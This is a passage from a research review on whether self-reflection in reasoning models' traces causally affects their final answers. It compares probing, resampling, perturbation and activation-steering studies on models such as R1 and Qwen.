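| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3 | 9.6 |

These figures support a link between reflection and real uncertainty. But the abstract's claim that turning points appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong, because confident traces still had about half as many turning points per step as the others.

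The link also becomes unclear at the level of individual steps. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the model was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in stretches without one, but this didn't hold on GPQA Diamond. The results for GPT-OSS were mixed too, and the trends changed substantially with the number of steps examined and the size a shift had to reach to count as large.

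Individual traces can fit the pattern closely. When asked what a line of Python 3 code would output, R1 became 90% confident in an answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it noticed the version difference, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to the right answer. Even here, the probe can't show whether writing about Python 3 changed the model's belief or reported a change that had already happened.

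### Removing a passage

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how single sentences in R1-Qwen 14B's reasoning traces affect its final answer. For a given sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write a different one. They then compared the final answers from the first group with those from the second group in which the new sentence had a different meaning.

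Suppose we apply this test to the "Hmm" passage in the handshake trace, and the model reaches 15 in 95% of continuations with the passage and 60% without it. The passage then raises accuracy by 35 percentage points, but the model would often have found its mistake without it.

Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, affected the final answer more than sentences that did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first got 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the right answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 13 set out a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and accuracy across the continuations rose sharply at that sentence.

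Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 gave an accuracy of zero. The model had chosen a better method but hadn't yet carried it out. This is a general weakness of forced answers, which don't measure the benefit of a reflection that helps only later.

If researchers remove a passage from a model's reasoning, the model may write the same thing again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the content no longer reappears. They found that in decision-making tasks, inserting text the model hadn't written had small and unstable effects compared with resampling, so a weak result from a hand-edited trace doesn't show that the original passage was unimportant.

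Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, alter the numbers in a step instead of removing it. They measure the model's confidence in its original final answer with and without the alteration, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the earlier numbers altered too. If $a$ and $b$ are the two changes in confidence, the step's score is

$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{2}$$

For example, altering a check might lower the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are damaged. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.155. The model hardly needs the check when the earlier steps are intact, but it can use the check when they aren't.

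When Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, worked on MATH problems, about 35% of the steps it wrote scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative, and some of them were self-checks. Models sometimes followed the altered numbers to a wrong answer even though the text contained a correct check. Steering them to pay attention to the check fixed at most about 51% of these cases.

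The 35% may be too high an estimate of useless reasoning. Zhao and colleagues force an answer immediately after each step, so a step like sentence 13 could look decorative because its benefit comes later.

### Changing the state before "wait"

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) looked for what leads R1-Llama 8B to write "wait". They trained a small network to break the model's activations down into 32,768 features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. They then estimated how much the probability of "wait" would change if each feature were set to zero at the token just before that word. From these estimates, they identified the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

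To test the features' causal effects, they steered the model with each one on a single problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100. Some features made the model start again, recall loosely related facts, express uncertainty or wrap up. Steering too strongly with several of the promoting features made the model output only "wait" repeatedly.

Troitskii and colleagues also steered the model with four features on 100 MATH-500 problems. Accuracy was 81% without steering. It was 84%, 81% and 79% with three of the features and 61% with the fourth, while the median response became 21% to 45% longer. So the model's state before "wait" influences how it continues, but making it restart or doubt itself more often didn't clearly improve its answers.

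Zhu and colleagues obtained larger gains. They first gave the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B the beginning of an R1 model's trace, up to the point where the R1 model had written "wait". The base model then reflected in 18.6% of cases, compared with 0.6% in its own solutions, though it may partly have been continuing the R1 model's style.

They next compared activations just before "wait" with activations at the same kinds of token, such as full stops, with no reflection in the next 100 tokens. The average difference was a direction they could add to increase reflection or subtract to reduce it.

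| MATH-500 | Normal | More reflection | Less reflection | "Wait" added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy | 44.8% | 56.8% | – | 46.0% |
| Average tokens | 1,294 | 2,671 | – | 3,986 |
| R1-Qwen 7B, accuracy | 92.7% | 93.5% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| Average tokens | 3,585 | 8,959 | 2,439 | 7,111 |

In the base model, steering gained far more than budget forcing and used fewer tokens, so response length can't be the whole explanation. A direction computed on GPQA Diamond also worked on MATH-500, which suggests the direction isn't specific to mathematics. In the R1 model, which already reflected in most of its solutions, steering more than doubled response length but gained only 0.8 points.

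It is less certain that reflection caused the base model's gain. Steering changes the activations throughout the response, so it could have helped in other ways, such as making the model more likely to finish in the required format. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B scored 16.2% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. The main comparison also doesn't include steering with a random direction of the same size, a control that Tsui used for the conversational-role direction.

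### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the trace. Kang and colleagues studied only the text after the first answer. Bogdan and colleagues studied only sentences before the model had settled on an answer. They used ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where reflection is most likely to make a difference. Reflection can therefore affect the answer before the model settles on one and have little effect afterward.

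The tasks differ too. Boppana and colleagues found the clearest cases of reasoning for display on recall questions, where a model either knows the answer or doesn't. Their probe also had to distinguish only four options. In an open mathematics problem, the model usually has to calculate the answer before a probe can detect it.

The findings on later solutions conflict more directly. Kang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Kang and colleagues found that stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Jiang and colleagues found that the model went from a right solution to a wrong one nearly three times as often as the reverse. The token limit may explain part of the conflict. The model used an average of 22,998 tokens in Kang and colleagues' tests, but Jiang and colleagues allowed only 16,000 in their main experiments, which may have cut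 many later solutions short. A model can also write a wrong second solution and still submit the first.

The display view is best supported for reflections that follow a settled answer. It also fits the finding that some models lose little accuracy when software suppresses their reflection markers. But it doesn't fit sentence 13, or the roughly one in five wrong first answers that Qwen3-8B went on to fix. Good evidence supports the opposing view's claim that models reflect more when they are uncertain, which could also explain why spontaneous changes of approach often accompany wrong answers. There is less evidence that the written words resolve the uncertainty, and most of it comes from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model.

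A stronger test would combine the methods on the same traces. Researchers could use a probe to find reflections where the predicted answer changes, then resample from just before each one while preventing the model from writing the same content. If accuracy fell, the written reflection had helped the model reach the right answer. If accuracy stayed the same, the answer had probably changed before the model wrote the reflection.
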